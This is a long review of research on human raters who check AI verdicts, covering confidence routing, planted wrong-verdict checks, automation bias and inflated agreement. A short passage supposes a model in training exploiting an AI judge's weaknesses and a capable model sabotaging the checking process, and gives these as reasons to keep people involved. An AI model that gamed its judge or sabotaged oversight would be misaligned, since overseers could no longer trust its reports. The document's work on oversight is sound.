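Only one study has tested routing on long texts. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried it with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini on eight sets of questions, including QuALITY, whose questions are about long passages. They asked the model each question 20 times and routed questions by its stated confidence, adjusted to match its accuracy on other questions. Routing raised overall accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, a gain too small for the study to detect reliably. It added 1.6 points on FACTS Search, a set of factual questions that need web searches,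 and nothing on QuALITY.

This follows from the formula for the gain. When h is smaller than a, sending claims to people lowers accuracy, so the best policy is never to route. On QuALITY, GPT-5 mini was right 80.6% of the time and the raters' majority answer was right 61.1% of the time. On the 16 test questions with the lowest confidence, the model still led by 62.5% to 37.5%. Sixteen questions is a very small sample, and the raters were lay people with no help finding the relevant passages. Still, this is the closest test to long-document checking, and it does not support routing to unassisted crowd workers.

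In the DeepMind study, people did better than the AI on sentences where the AI had low confidence. But Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini's confidence scores did not separate right answers from wrong ones well enough to identify such cases, and were no better than chance on questions about deception. A project that plans to send low-confidence claims to raters should first check, on a labelled sample, that the raters are more accurate than the model on those claims.

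### What is left for human raters

The DeepMind checker used a model from 2024, and checkers have improved a great deal since. Shi and colleagues' results on FACTS Search suggest that routing helps less as checkers improve. Unassisted raters reached 80.4% accuracy by majority vote. Combining them with Claude Sonnet, which scored 81.2%, raised accuracy by up to 5 points. Combining them with Gemini 3 Flash, which scored 89.2%, raised it by at most 0.4 points, which could easily be chance.

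People could still have improved on even the stronger model's answers. A perfect router, which picks the right answer whenever either the people or the model has it, would have scored 93.3% with Gemini. Across all eight datasets, people were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of questions. But those cases are hard to identify, and the best routing policies did no better on average than the more accurate of the two sources alone. Jain, who led both this study and the one by Xu and colleagues, has since helped to found a nonprofit to build combined systems (*Former Google Researchers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid to Prevent Rogue Models*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026), and so had good reason to want better results.

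Jain and colleagues give three reasons to keep people involved even if AI checkers become more accurate. The first is that people make different mistakes from AI checkers. A model in training can learn to exploit an AI judge's weaknesses, but exploiting a person and an AI together is harder. Shi and colleagues' data support the premise, since the errors of people and models overlapped less than those of Sonnet and Gemini. A person was therefore a more useful second opinion than another model.

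Their second reason is that people are the source of human values, so an AI can't settle by itself whether its behaviour is acceptable to them. This reason is weaker for claim checking, because whether a patient's notes mention a procedure isn't a matter of values, although how strictly to interpret "supported" partly depends on them.

The third is trust. A capable model might sabotage the checking process, and institutions have long guarded against dishonest people but have very little experience with dishonest AI. A rater who copies the model's verdict offers no protection against sabotage, so the argument holds only for labels that raters produce independently.

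A reader who commented on a blog post about the work by Bridgers, Jain and colleagues argued against keeping people in control. The commenter said that people are inconsistent, and that their answers change with the wording of a question or with what they have recently read. The commenter also argued that a committee of human reviewers is a physical system, so a good enough AI could predict its decision, and an accurate prediction would make the meeting unnecessary. Keeping people in control may also expose the process to more manipulation, the commenter added, because an AI can influence people.

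Bridgers and colleagues replied that some human input is needed to check whether the predictions are accurate, and that it would have to continue because values change and systems drift. They accepted that people might have much less to do once an AI had passed such a check.

For claim checking, this exchange suggests collecting fewer, more careful labels that test the model, rather than large numbers of routine ones. Crowd workers who are less accurate than the model cannot test it well, with or without quotations. Testing it requires raters who can find its mistakes, including the confident ones that routing never sends to anyone, and some way to verify that the raters looked for them.

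## How can check items reveal raters who simply accept the machine's verdict?

A rater who has read the source document and a rater who has copied the model's verdict will usually give a claim the same label when the verdict is right, but their labels differ when it is wrong. In ordinary work nobody knows which verdicts are wrong, so researchers add check items with verdicts they know to be wrong.

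### Why agreement with a correct verdict proves nothing

Suppose that a rater adopts the verdict on a share d of claims and judges the rest alone, with accuracy a. If claims with right and wrong verdicts are equally hard for people, then:

accuracy where the verdict is right = d + (1 − d) × a

accuracy where the verdict is wrong = (1 − d) × a

A rater's rate of deference, d, is their accuracy on claims where the machine's verdict is right minus their accuracy on claims where it is wrong. A rater who never defers and is right 70% of the time scores 70% on both kinds of claim. An equally able rater who defers on 80% of claims scores 94% where the verdict is right and 14% where it is wrong.

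A test made of ordinary claims would therefore rank the deferring rater above the careful one. If the model is right on 90% of claims, the deferring rater scores 86% overall and the careful one 70%. Adding more claims that the model got right doesn't help, because a rater can score well on them either by judging them well or by copying the model.

Timing is a poor substitute for check items. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 crowd workers check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables in company reports. The workers spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong figures and 55 on right ones, and they took as long when they answered incorrectly as when they answered correctly. The researchers suggest watching for people who accept or reject every suggestion. That would catch the most obvious cases, but when a model is right 98% of the time,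 a good rater also accepts nearly everything.

### Four kinds of check

The simplest check is an instruction hidden in the text, such as an order to choose a particular answer. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) used these checks in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, where crowd workers labelled German TikTok comments for hostility to immigrants. They included about ten per 100 comments in a qualifying test and three per 100 in the main round. One worker followed only two of three instructions, missed the 80% threshold and had to leave. Another passed, but the researchers dropped this worker too because their hostility labels agreed so little with other workers' (an average kappa of 0.13). The workers saw no AI verdicts, but the second case shows that someone can pass the checks and still judge badly.

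The second kind is an easy item with a known answer, which some researchers call a honeypot. *DeepFact*, for example, hid claims with known answers among those that experts checked. The third is a deliberately damaged item. In *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025), trained raters scored AI-written answers and summaries, some of which the researchers had altered to deserve a low score. The fourth is a wrong-verdict check, which shows the rater machine output that is known to be wrong.

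Some raters who defer to the machine read the claim but don't check whether the source supports it, while others accept the verdict without reading anything.

| Check | Reads the claim, accepts the verdict | Accepts the verdict unread |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | Passes | Fails |
| Easy item with a correct verdict | Passes | Passes |
| Damaged item, and the software flags the damage | Passes | Passes |
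| Damaged item with obvious damage that the software leaves unflagged | Usually passes | Fails |
| Wrong verdict that only the source exposes | Fails | Fails |

Only the items in the last row catch both. The two rows for damaged items differ because of the order in which researchers damage the text and run the software. If they damage the text first, the software may flag the damage for the rater. This happened in the translation study by Sarti and colleagues, who planted their 13 serious errors before generating the highlights. One set of highlights covered all 13, and most of the others covered more than 62%. A translator who changed whatever was highlighted would have corrected many of the errors.

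### Omission checks and commission checks

A wrong-verdict check can test for either of the two errors that deference causes. The hospital claim about intubation can serve for both.

| Error tested | Claim | Verdict on screen | What a deferring rater does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | "The patient was intubated due to worsening septic shock" | Supported | Accepts a false claim |
| Commission | "Staff intubated the patient for a procedure" | Not supported | Rejects a true claim |

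To build an omission check, researchers take a claim that the source supports, change a detail so that the source contradicts it, and show the verdict "supported" or leave the claim unmarked. For a commission check, they keep the claim unchanged and switch the verdict to "not supported". If the tool shows an explanation, the explanation has to argue for the wrong verdict, as in the CSIRO experiment, or the mismatch will reveal the check to raters.

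A project needs both kinds, because a rater can pass every omission check by rejecting everything. A worked example in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) illustrates the problem. Reviewers whose software has failed detect 21.5% of errors if they raise false alarms on 5% of sound work. If they tolerate false alarms on 20%, they detect 50.6%. Signal detection theory measures the underlying ability as:

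d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations from the mean of a normal curve. Here d′ (unrelated to the d used above for deference) is −0.79 + 1.64 in the first case and 0.01 + 0.84 in the second, or about 0.86 both times. The reviewers caught more than twice as many errors in the second case but were no better at telling sound work from faulty work. Gan and Gan therefore recommend scoring false alarms as well as misses.

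If the software highlights the sentence that contradicts a check item's verdict, the item tests whether the rater reads the highlights. To test whether the rater looks beyond them, that sentence has to be elsewhere in the document. A rater could pass the first kind of item and fail the second, so a project should report results for the two kinds separately.

Some unassisted raters should judge the same planted claims to provide a baseline. Under the simple model above, the rate of deference is 1 minus the ratio of the catch rate with the verdict to the catch rate without it. For the two raters in the example, that is 1 − 0.14 / 0.70, or 80%.

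### Keeping the checks plausible and hidden

Wrong verdicts look most natural when they copy mistakes that models make. Beck and colleagues based their wrong suggestions on errors a language model had made on the same kind of table: figures from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions, garbled digits, and figures that broke the rules for what counts. They wrote the suggestions by hand, so they controlled which tables contained an error and what type it was.

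In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted wrong AI scores, some too high and some too low. Twelve experts first rated 12 teaching videos without help, then saw the AI's scores and comments and could revise their own scores. The planted scores differed from the AI's original ones by at least two points on a five-point scale. There were no more than three per video, and they looked the same as real scores. The instructions warned that the assistant could be wrong and told the experts to verify, but did not mention planted scores.

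In *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), a team at Google tested whether translation raters made commission errors. Professional translators reviewed documents in which an earlier rater or an automatic system had marked the errors. In one document per language pair, the researchers added false marks, each covering one or two words, and avoided any text that three earlier raters had marked. They labelled each false mark as a major error so that it would be clearly wrong. To make the false marks stand out less, they mixed them with the real marks of whichever rater had found the most errors. They left these documents out of all their other analyses, as any project should do with its check items.

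Some planted items are too crude to measure deference. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised language models, participants listed new uses for a paperclip and could copy suggestions from an AI. Ten of the suggestions were impossible, such as slicing loaves of bread, and the study measured overreliance by how many of these each person submitted. But copying carried no penalty, so someone who just wanted a long list could appear overreliant without believing the AI. In claim checking, raters need a clear reason to reject a wrong verdict and a source that proves it wrong.

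### The ESA-AI experiment

The best-known use of such checks with pre-filled labels comes from translation evaluation. In Error Span Annotation (ESA), a rater marks the faulty parts of a translation as minor or major errors, then scores the whole from 0 to 100. *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024, revised 2025) introduced ESA-AI, in which GEMBA, a checker that prompts GPT-4, first marks the likely errors. Raters can then delete, move or add marks and change their severity before scoring the translation themselves.

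The researchers hired 21 professional translators, all native German speakers, and used 207 English segments averaging 18 words. They had 13 sets of German translations of these segments, 12 by machine and one by people. To measure agreement, they ran ESA-AI twice with different raters, and about 30% of the raters repeated their work two months later.

| Measure | ESA | ESA-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per segment | 58 | 52 |
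| Error marks per segment | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Average score | 81.8 | 76.7 |
| Agreement between raters, scores | 0.376 | 0.533 |
| Agreement between raters, error marks | 0.327 | 0.671 |
| Agreement with own earlier work, scores | 0.222 | 0.486 |

The agreement figures are Spearman correlations, which equal 1 when two rankings are identical. Zouhar and colleagues accept that the pre-filled marks caused the high agreement on marks. They give more weight to the scores because the AI did not suggest scores. But all the raters looked at the same AI marks just before scoring, so their scores were not independent of the AI either.

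ESA-AI saved only 10% of the time per segment. The paper stresses a larger saving, from 71 seconds per error mark to 31. Most of that comes from the AI, which had already made an average of 1.51 marks per segment before any rater saw it. (Dividing 58 seconds by 0.45 marks gives about 129 seconds, so the paper must have calculated the 71 in some other way.)

For every 100 segments, the researchers included 12 checks in which they had damaged the translation without marking the damage. In one, a sentence about a postponed meeting became "He postponed the meeting squirrels are never." The AI had correctly marked "He", which should have been "They", but the nonsense at the end was unmarked. Each rater also saw the undamaged version at another point, so the researchers could compare the rater's responses to the two versions.

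| How raters could pass | ESA | ESA-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the damaged version a lower score | 86% | 76% |
| Put more error marks on the damaged version | 54% | 61% |
| Marked the damaged words | 56% | 71% |
| Average of the three | 65% | 69% |

Raters also became more sceptical after a check, accepting 84% of the AI's marks in the document just before one and 73% in the document just after. Over the whole job, however, they removed, kept and added marks at a steady rate. Zouhar and colleagues concluded that the raters had not relied too much on the AI and that automation bias was low.

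### Was automation bias low?

The checks support this conclusion less strongly than the averages of 65% and 69% suggest, because the three measures disagree. Assisted raters marked the damaged words more often than unassisted raters (71% of the time against 56%) but gave the damaged version a lower score less often (76% against 86%). Many unassisted raters must have noticed the damage without marking it, since they lowered the score far more often than they marked the words. A screen already full of marks may encourage people to add another, so the rise in marking could reflect a change in marking habits more than in attention. The drop from 86% to 76% is more worrying because the scores are used to rank the translation systems, though the paper gives no margin of error for either change.

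The checks also covered only omissions. None put a false mark on a sound translation, the mistake GEMBA is more likely to make because its designers preferred false alarms to missed errors. Assisted raters started with 1.51 marks per segment and finished with 1.63, over three times as many as unassisted raters made. The experiment can't show whether unassisted raters miss most errors or assisted raters accept many marks that they would never have made.

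The damage was also easy to see, since a German speaker would notice the squirrels without reading the English. The checks caught raters who had stopped reading, but not those who read the translation and trusted the AI on whether it matched the original. A fluent translation with the wrong date would have tested whether raters compared the two texts themselves.

Steady editing rules out the possibility that raters gradually began deferring to the AI, but they may have deferred from the start. Going by the paper's breakdown of edits, they left about 65% of segments exactly as the AI had marked them, though some of those segments needed no changes. Raters also accepted fewer of the AI's marks after a check, which is more revealing. If the checks came at random points, the AI's marks were equally good before and after them, so the raters' standards must have changed. Either they had been accepting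 some marks too easily before the check, or they rejected some good ones after it.

Where the AI marked nothing, raters added nothing in 88% of cases. Zouhar and colleagues take this as confirmation that the AI misses few errors, but raters who trusted unmarked text would have produced the same figure. They are more cautious elsewhere, advising against using ESA-AI labels to evaluate automatic checkers. They also point out that GEMBA, which runs on GPT-4, and the assisted raters both ranked a GPT-4 translation system first.

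### What false marks and false scores revealed

The Google team ran the missing commission test, which measured how often translators accepted false error marks. The translators left 12.8% of these marks unchanged for Chinese to English and 24.8% for English to German, though the researchers had expected almost none. The median rater left 8.8% and 13.5% unchanged, so a few raters pulled the averages up. One English–German rater left 78.8% unchanged. Some of the marked words may have contained real errors that all three earlier raters had missed, but hardly enough to explain that figure.

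Most of these translators did check, and they could tell good marks from bad. Without knowing where the marks came from, they kept 81% to 83% of their own earlier marks, 62% to 67% of a colleague's and about 48% of an automatic system's. This somewhat supports Zouhar and colleagues' view that professionals need not defer much. It also suggests that one person may accept nearly everything even when the average acceptance rate is low, which is a good reason to give every rater enough check items to measure them individually.

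The experts in the teaching-video study did worse, even though they had been warned and had already watched the videos. They caught 51% of the scores that were too high and 40% of those that were too low, and wrongly objected to 10% of the sound ones. Dong and colleagues emphasise that the experts' agreement ratings ranked a randomly chosen sound score above a randomly chosen planted one 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, so the experts did tend to trust wrong scores less. Some misses may be honest differences of opinion, because teaching quality is partly a matter of taste.

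### How many checks are enough?

A project might give each rater five wrong-verdict checks and flag anyone who catches at most one. If a rater catches each error with probability p, and the checks are independent, the chance of a flag is:

P(flag) = (1 − p)⁵ + 5p(1 − p)⁴

The careful rater, who catches 70%, has a 0.002 + 0.028, or about 3%, chance of being flagged. For the rater who defers on 80% of claims and so catches 14%, the chance is 0.470 + 0.383, or about 85%. The table also includes a rater who defers on 40% of claims, and a longer, ten-check test that flags anyone who catches at most three.

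| Rater | Catch rate | Flagged with 5 checks | Flagged with 10 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never defers | 70% | 3% | 1% |
| Defers on 40% of claims | 42% | 30% | 33% |
| Defers on 80% of claims | 14% | 85% | 96% |

Both tests detect heavy deference but mostly miss moderate deference, which may well be more common. Moderate deference is easier to measure across a whole team than in a single rater. Twenty raters with five checks each produce 100 results, enough to estimate the team's average catch rate to within about ten percentage points, or somewhat less precisely if raters differ a lot.

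The five-check rule wrongly flags about 3% of careful raters, but their share of everyone flagged depends on how many raters defer. If ten in 100 defer heavily, the rule flags about 8.5 of them and 2.8 of the 90 careful raters, so a quarter of those flagged are careful. If only five in 100 defer heavily, that share is about 40%. Giving everyone flagged a second set of five checks removes most of these false flags. Only 0.1% of careful raters would fail both sets, compared with 73% of those who defer heavily.

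### False accusations

The calculation assumes that a careful rater catches 70% of the errors, but the catch rate depends on the type of error. In the greenhouse gas study, workers caught 82% of garbled digits, 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, and only 31% of figures that broke the counting rules. Among people who catch errors at these average rates, the flagging rule would flag 0.4% if all five checks were garbled digits, but 51% if all five broke the counting rules. Most of the people flagged in the second case would have misunderstood the counting rules, and they need training more than a warning about trusting the AI. Trying the checks on unassisted raters first would show how hard the checks are.

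The answer key for a check item can also be wrong. If one of the five "wrong" verdicts is actually right, a careful rater will usually agree with it, and the project will count that as a failure. This doubles the chance of flagging a careful rater, from 3% to 6%. The worry is realistic because Dong and colleagues threw out eight of their 34 planted scores after reviewing them, some because the experts had no clear consensus and others because nobody could have spotted the error from the video alone.

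The measured rate of deference can depend heavily on the answer key, as a study of medical images shows. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) had 51 high-school students look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays with help from an AI that was wrong on 30% of them by the original labels. By those labels, the students agreed with a wrong AI answer in 15.6% of their decisions. A radiologist and two trainees then graded the images again and judged 23 of them too borderline to call. Excluding them reduced the figure to 11.4%, and correcting the labels on five of the remaining 27 reduced it to 7.8%.

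Correcting the labels removed 101 apparent instances of student overreliance on three images and added 51 on two others that the old labels had hidden. The new answer key is also open to doubt, because the three people who wrote it agreed only slightly before they discussed the images (a kappa of 0.18 on the full grading scale). Baltay and colleagues conclude only that the results were unstable between two sets of expert labels. The lesson for claim checking is to avoid borderline claims and to have several people confirm each answer against the source before using it to judge anyone.

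### Whether to remove raters

Spiliopoulou and colleagues removed raters who repeatedly failed checks and had others redo their work. Waiting for repeated failures is sensible. Hakimi and colleagues set a threshold of 80% on three checks, which meant that raters had to pass all three. A rater who passes 95% of such checks would still fail at least one of three about 14% of the time.

A project can also keep all its raters and give some labels more weight. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (Braylan, Marabella and colleagues, 2023) describes methods that estimate each rater's reliability and weight their labels accordingly. Many of these methods estimate reliability from how often raters agree with one another. If two of three raters copy the model, such a method will count the copies as a consensus and give the independent rater the least weight. Braylan and colleagues warn that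 combining labels can amplify a bias that raters share, and they cite earlier researchers who consider items with known answers essential in such cases.

The check items must include some on which the machine's verdict is wrong, and the method should estimate each rater's reliability on those items separately. Otherwise it will give the rater who defers to the machine and scores 86% overall more weight than the careful rater who scores 70%.

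Removing a flagged rater does not correct the labels they have already produced, and the check items cannot show which of those labels were copied from the machine. Someone has to label the claims again without seeing the verdicts, or at least relabel a sample large enough to estimate how many are wrong.

### When natural errors become rare

Researchers don't need to plant wrong verdicts if they have gold labels and the model makes enough mistakes of its own. Jain and colleagues took this approach with web fact-checking, where their checker was wrong on about 236 of 1,918 sentences. A checker that was wrong on 1% of them would have left only about 19 mistakes to study for the same amount of labelling.

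When check items are the model's natural errors, raters' accuracy also needs to be compared with that of unassisted people. Xu and colleagues studied 122 questions on which their model had low confidence, of which it answered 46 correctly and 76 incorrectly. Showing people the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions it got right and by 5.3 points, which was not significant, on those it got wrong. Because accuracy did not fall on the questions the model got wrong, the comparison with unassisted people shows no overreliance, although the researchers describe the difference between the two gains as a sign of it.

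Raters also have less reason to check when errors are rare. In an example from *Counting the Bandages* (2026), checking every line of a draft takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes ten hours, so full checking is worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts (27 / 600) contain an error. When the study tested this idea on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, the reviewer looked up more lines when told that errors were more common, though not in the pattern the theory predicts. Looking up one line caught 32% of the planted errors, three lines caught 48%, and nine caught all of them.

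The result is not direct evidence about people, but the arithmetic applies to anyone with limited time. If 1% of a model's drafts contained errors, planting errors in another 4% would make full checking worthwhile again, provided that missing a planted error is penalized as heavily as missing a real one. Planted errors can therefore keep raters alert as well as test them.

Raters' catch rate on planted errors could overstate how many natural ones they find, because raters who meet one wrong verdict in every 20 claims may be more watchful than raters who meet one in every 200. The natural errors that remain in a strong model's output are probably also harder to spot than planted ones. Acceptance dropped after the ESA-AI checks, which shows that a check can change behaviour, though subtler errors may change it less. Beck and colleagues made the first three suggestions either all right or all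 wrong, and it made no difference to how workers handled the next seven.

### The missing test on long documents

No published study of long-document factuality appears to have given raters both highlights and verdicts, then used checks with wrong verdicts to find out who deferred. The closest studies did only part of this. In the CSIRO experiment, people who saw explanations of wrong answers did not have the article. In the GenAudit trial, the software was not prevented from flagging the planted errors. Ding and colleagues used highlights on full documents and had their two raters pass a quiz on difficult cases before starting, but a quiz shows only that raters can judge well, not whether they continue to do so once the work is routine.

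A suitable study could use existing tools. Raters would check claims against a source of at least several thousand words. Some would see highlights alone, some highlights and a verdict, and some neither. All would get the same planted claims, with errors of both kinds, and the highlights would include the decisive passage for only half of those claims. The ESA-AI checks took raters a few seconds of reading, but checking a claim about a long document can take several minutes, so raters would be much more tempted to accept a wrong verdict than in any of the experiments so far.

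## Does higher agreement between assisted raters mean better labels?

When a project has no wrong-verdict checks, agreement between raters is often the main evidence of label quality. Assistance can raise agreement considerably, as in the ESA-AI experiment by Zouhar and colleagues, where agreement on scores rose from 0.376 to 0.533. Agreement may rise because raters see the same evidence and judge better, or because they copy the same verdict. Beck and colleagues warn that if raters are copying, agreement may overstate the quality of the labels. Shared evidence does not always raise agreement. When Krishna and colleagues gave raters software highlights with no verdict to copy, kappa fell from 0.71 to 0.64.

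### A simple model of copying

The following model uses invented numbers to illustrate how copying raises agreement. Raters choose between "supported" and "not supported". On each claim, a rater adopts the machine's verdict with probability d and otherwise judges alone. The verdict is right with probability q, the rater's own judgement is right with probability p, and all these events are independent. A rater's accuracy is then:

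accuracy = dq + (1 − d)p

Both raters defer on a share d² of claims, and there they always agree. On a share 2d(1 − d), one defers and the other judges alone, so they agree if the verdict and the judgement are both right or both wrong. On the remaining (1 − d)², both judge alone. Adding these up gives:

agreement = d² + 2d(1 − d)[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] + (1 − d)²[p² + (1 − p)²]

If p and q are both 0.75, raters label 75% of claims correctly however often they defer to the model. Two raters who never defer agree on 62.5% of claims. If each independently defers on 60% of claims, both defer on 36% and always agree there. They agree on 62.5% of the rest, so their overall agreement is 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.625, or 76%. When half of the claims are supported, chance agreement is 50%, so this deferral raises kappa from 0.25 to 0.52.

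Better judgement could produce the same rise in agreement. Raters who never defer would also agree on 76% of claims if each were right about 86% of the time.

| | No assistance | Deference on 60% of claims | Better judgement, no deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one rater | 75% | 75% | 86% |
| Agreement between two such raters | 62.5% | 76% | 76% |
| Kappa | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Agreement with the model's verdict | 62.5% | 85% | 68% |
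| Agreement with an unassisted rater | 62.5% | 62.5% | 68% |
| Accuracy of a majority vote of three | 84% | 78% | 95% |

Deference lowers the accuracy of the majority vote from 84% to 78%, although each rater is as accurate as before. Voting works when raters make different mistakes, because the others can outvote the one who is wrong, but raters who copy a wrong verdict all make the same mistake. A project that pays for three labels per claim therefore gets less accurate results for the same money, even though its kappa rises.

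Deferring to the model's verdict raises agreement between raters even when the verdict is less accurate than they are. If the verdict's accuracy, q, is 0.65, deferring on 60% of claims lowers each rater's accuracy to 69% but raises agreement to 74%. If q is 0.90, the same rate of deference raises each rater's accuracy to 84%. Copying a good model therefore improves the labels, but it also makes them less useful for testing that model.

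In real data, some claims are hard for everyone, and people and models often get the same ones wrong. This raises agreement even when nobody copies the model, so kappa alone is not enough to calculate how often raters defer to it.

### Raters who reviewed a model's suggestions

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much a model's suggestions changed people's labels, using over 7,000 annotations from 410 crowd workers. In the main experiment, workers read 200 short excerpts from group conversations in New York about the pandemic and vaccination and ticked whichever of 20 themes applied, such as whether family and friends had influenced a speaker's health decisions. Five workers labelled each excerpt in each condition, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

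One group worked without suggestions. The others saw GPT-4's suggestions in one of three forms:

- a list of suggested tags below the excerpt
- the same list, described as coming from AI
- highlights already placed on the suggested answers in the form

| Measure | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average seconds per excerpt | 54 | 66–79 |
| Share of GPT-4's labels chosen by at least three of five workers | 40% | 81–87% |
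| Share of GPT-4's labels chosen by all five | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's F1 score against the majority labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The last figure is for the plain list. The 38% comes from the highlighted form, where following the suggestion took the least effort.

No form of assistance saved time. Workers with suggestions also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were, which may explain some of the extra seconds they took. These workers reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task.

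GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, but its measured performance rose by 0.32 when assisted labels were used as the gold labels. For one theme, health education by community organisations, its score rose from 0.20 to 0.76. When the experiment was repeated with suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

The suggestions also changed the labels enough that a health department could draw quite different conclusions from them. Unassisted workers found only four excerpts in which someone had based a health decision on data, which made this the rarest of three personal motives. With GPT-4's list on the screen, workers found 19, and the motive tied for second place.

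The task was subjective, and workers' agreement was low to moderate even without suggestions, so these results do not show that the assisted labels were worse. With 20 themes to consider, unassisted workers may also have missed some that the suggestions would have reminded them of. But GPT-4 and Llama matched each other (F1 of 0.62) better than either matched the unassisted workers, so the models may have interpreted some themes differently from people. Raters might be more likely to reject a suggestion that the source plainly contradicts, but the experiment did not test this.

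### Why the understanding checks could miss deference

Each worker also answered two check items meant to test basic understanding. The overall failure rate was 11.6% and did not differ significantly between conditions. Schroeder and colleagues take this as basic reassurance that the suggestions had not stopped people from understanding the task.

These checks could easily have missed deference. The researchers looked for check items among excerpts on which nearly all unassisted workers agreed about a theme, and for New York they chose four on which 13 or 14 of 15 had agreed. Models usually get such clear cases right too, so a worker could pass by copying GPT-4's suggestion.

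### Agreement that copying cannot explain

The translation study by Riley and colleagues provides better evidence that a second look can improve labels. Three professional translators separately marked the errors in each translation. One then revised their own marks, and the other two revised each other's. The researchers compared the first translator's revised marks with those of the other two. The two sides of each comparison had no translator in common and started from different marks, so the translators could not have agreed by copying the same ones.

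Agreement still rose. The overlap in marked text, on a scale from 0 to 1, went from 0.31–0.32 to 0.36–0.37 for Chinese to English and from 0.32–0.35 to 0.38–0.39 for English to German. Some of this increase could come from translators marking more text, which makes overlap more likely. But they also agreed more often on which of two translations was better. For English to German, this agreement rose from 0.57–0.58 to 0.65–0.66.

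The improvement came mainly from marking errors that translators had missed the first time. When they revised their own marks, they deleted 10% to 11% of them and added new ones equal to 30% to 41% of the original number. When they revised a colleague's marks, they deleted 21% to 25% and added 55% to 59%.

Translators also revised marks from two automatic systems. Riley and colleagues judged the results by comparing them with other translators' revisions of human marks. In three of four cases, translators who started from machine marks agreed with those revisions more than translators who started from scratch. In one comparison, agreement was 0.428 against 0.368 for English to German and 0.375 against 0.332 for Chinese to English. In another, the gain was smaller for English to German (0.401 against 0.384) and absent for Chinese to English (0.337 both times).

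This is a much better test than agreement among people who all saw the same machine marks. Riley and colleagues conclude that automatic marks improve human labels at no extra cost. But the translators who revised machine marks had already marked the same translations from scratch, so some of the gain may come from seeing the text again, as it did when they revised their own marks. In a fairer test, translators who were new to the text would revise the machine marks. The averages also include the translator who kept most of the planted false marks, so a better average does not mean that every translator checked the marks.

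### Was the model right when raters disagreed with it?

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence on claim checking. Trained raters decided whether a cited passage fully, partly or not at all supported a sentence in an AI-written answer. Most passages were between 500 and 1,000 characters long. The raters worked alone on 22 topics and saw GPT-4o's label on 14 others. Their labels matched GPT-4o's 56% of the time when they worked alone and 72% when they saw its label. The topics differed, and the figures measure agreement with the model, so they do not show whether raters agreed more with one another.

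GPT-4o may have helped raters notice things they would have missed. An independent judge labelled 537 sentence–passage pairs on which a rater and GPT-4o had disagreed. On topics where raters had worked alone, the judge agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the rater 31%. On the assisted topics, the figures were 52% and 37%. Some raters had overlooked a supporting statement in the middle or at the end of a passage. Seeing a conflicting label might well have prompted them to correct that mistake.

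Raters with assistance still disagreed with GPT-4o in some cases. They answered "no support" where GPT-4o had answered "full support" in 6.3% of cases, compared with 5.9% without assistance. About two fifths of the additional matches were on "partial support", the middle category, where the right label is often debatable.

But the judge reviewed only disagreements. When an assisted rater copied one of GPT-4o's mistakes, the two labels matched, so the judge didn't review them. The study therefore provides some evidence that GPT-4o's labels could improve human ones, but none about how often raters copied its errors. Reviewing a random sample of the agreements would have provided that evidence.

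### Mistakes that raters share

Raters can also agree because they misunderstand the same thing. In an experiment by Beck and colleagues, workers checked greenhouse gas figures that were supposedly AI-generated and caught only 31% of the ones that broke the counting rules. At that rate, two workers who judged such a figure separately would agree 57% of the time, and in about five out of six of those cases both would have accepted the mistake.

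Workers can agree on a wrong answer without a suggestion leading them to it. One suggested figure, for BlackBerry, was correct, but only 21% of workers accepted it. To recognise it as correct, they had to know two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Two workers would agree about this figure 67% of the time, nearly always by wrongly rejecting it. Every worker saw suggestions, so Beck and colleagues could not measure how many of the mistakes workers would have made anyway.

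Beck and colleagues tested whether the design of the form influenced workers. Half of the workers had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. This extra step made them more likely to accept suggestions, so they let more wrong figures through but also rejected fewer right ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for workers' characteristics and the time they took. The researchers suggest having one group judge the figures and another supply the corrections.

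Accuracy also varied with workers' attitudes to AI. A week before the task, 1,230 of the 2,784 workers answered a survey about AI and automation. The more sceptical respondents were more accurate because they missed fewer errors, although they also rejected more correct figures. Workers who had not taken the survey performed much like those who viewed AI favourably. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference.

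These attitudes were not randomly assigned, so something else about the sceptics may explain their accuracy. If attitudes do affect accuracy, a team of AI enthusiasts could agree because they all miss the same errors. Beck and colleagues raise this concern about AI researchers who evaluate automated systems themselves.

Raters share influences other than a machine's verdict. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) summarises experiments in which people labelled posts for hate speech differently when the questions appeared on one screen instead of two. They also became slightly less likely to call a post hateful or offensive as they worked through the task. Raters who use the same form in the same way may agree partly for these reasons.

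### Scoring a model against labels it helped to write

Evaluation becomes circular when a model's output influences the labels used to score it. In the model of copying above, the machine is right on 75% of claims but matches 85% of the labels from raters who defer to it on 60% of claims.

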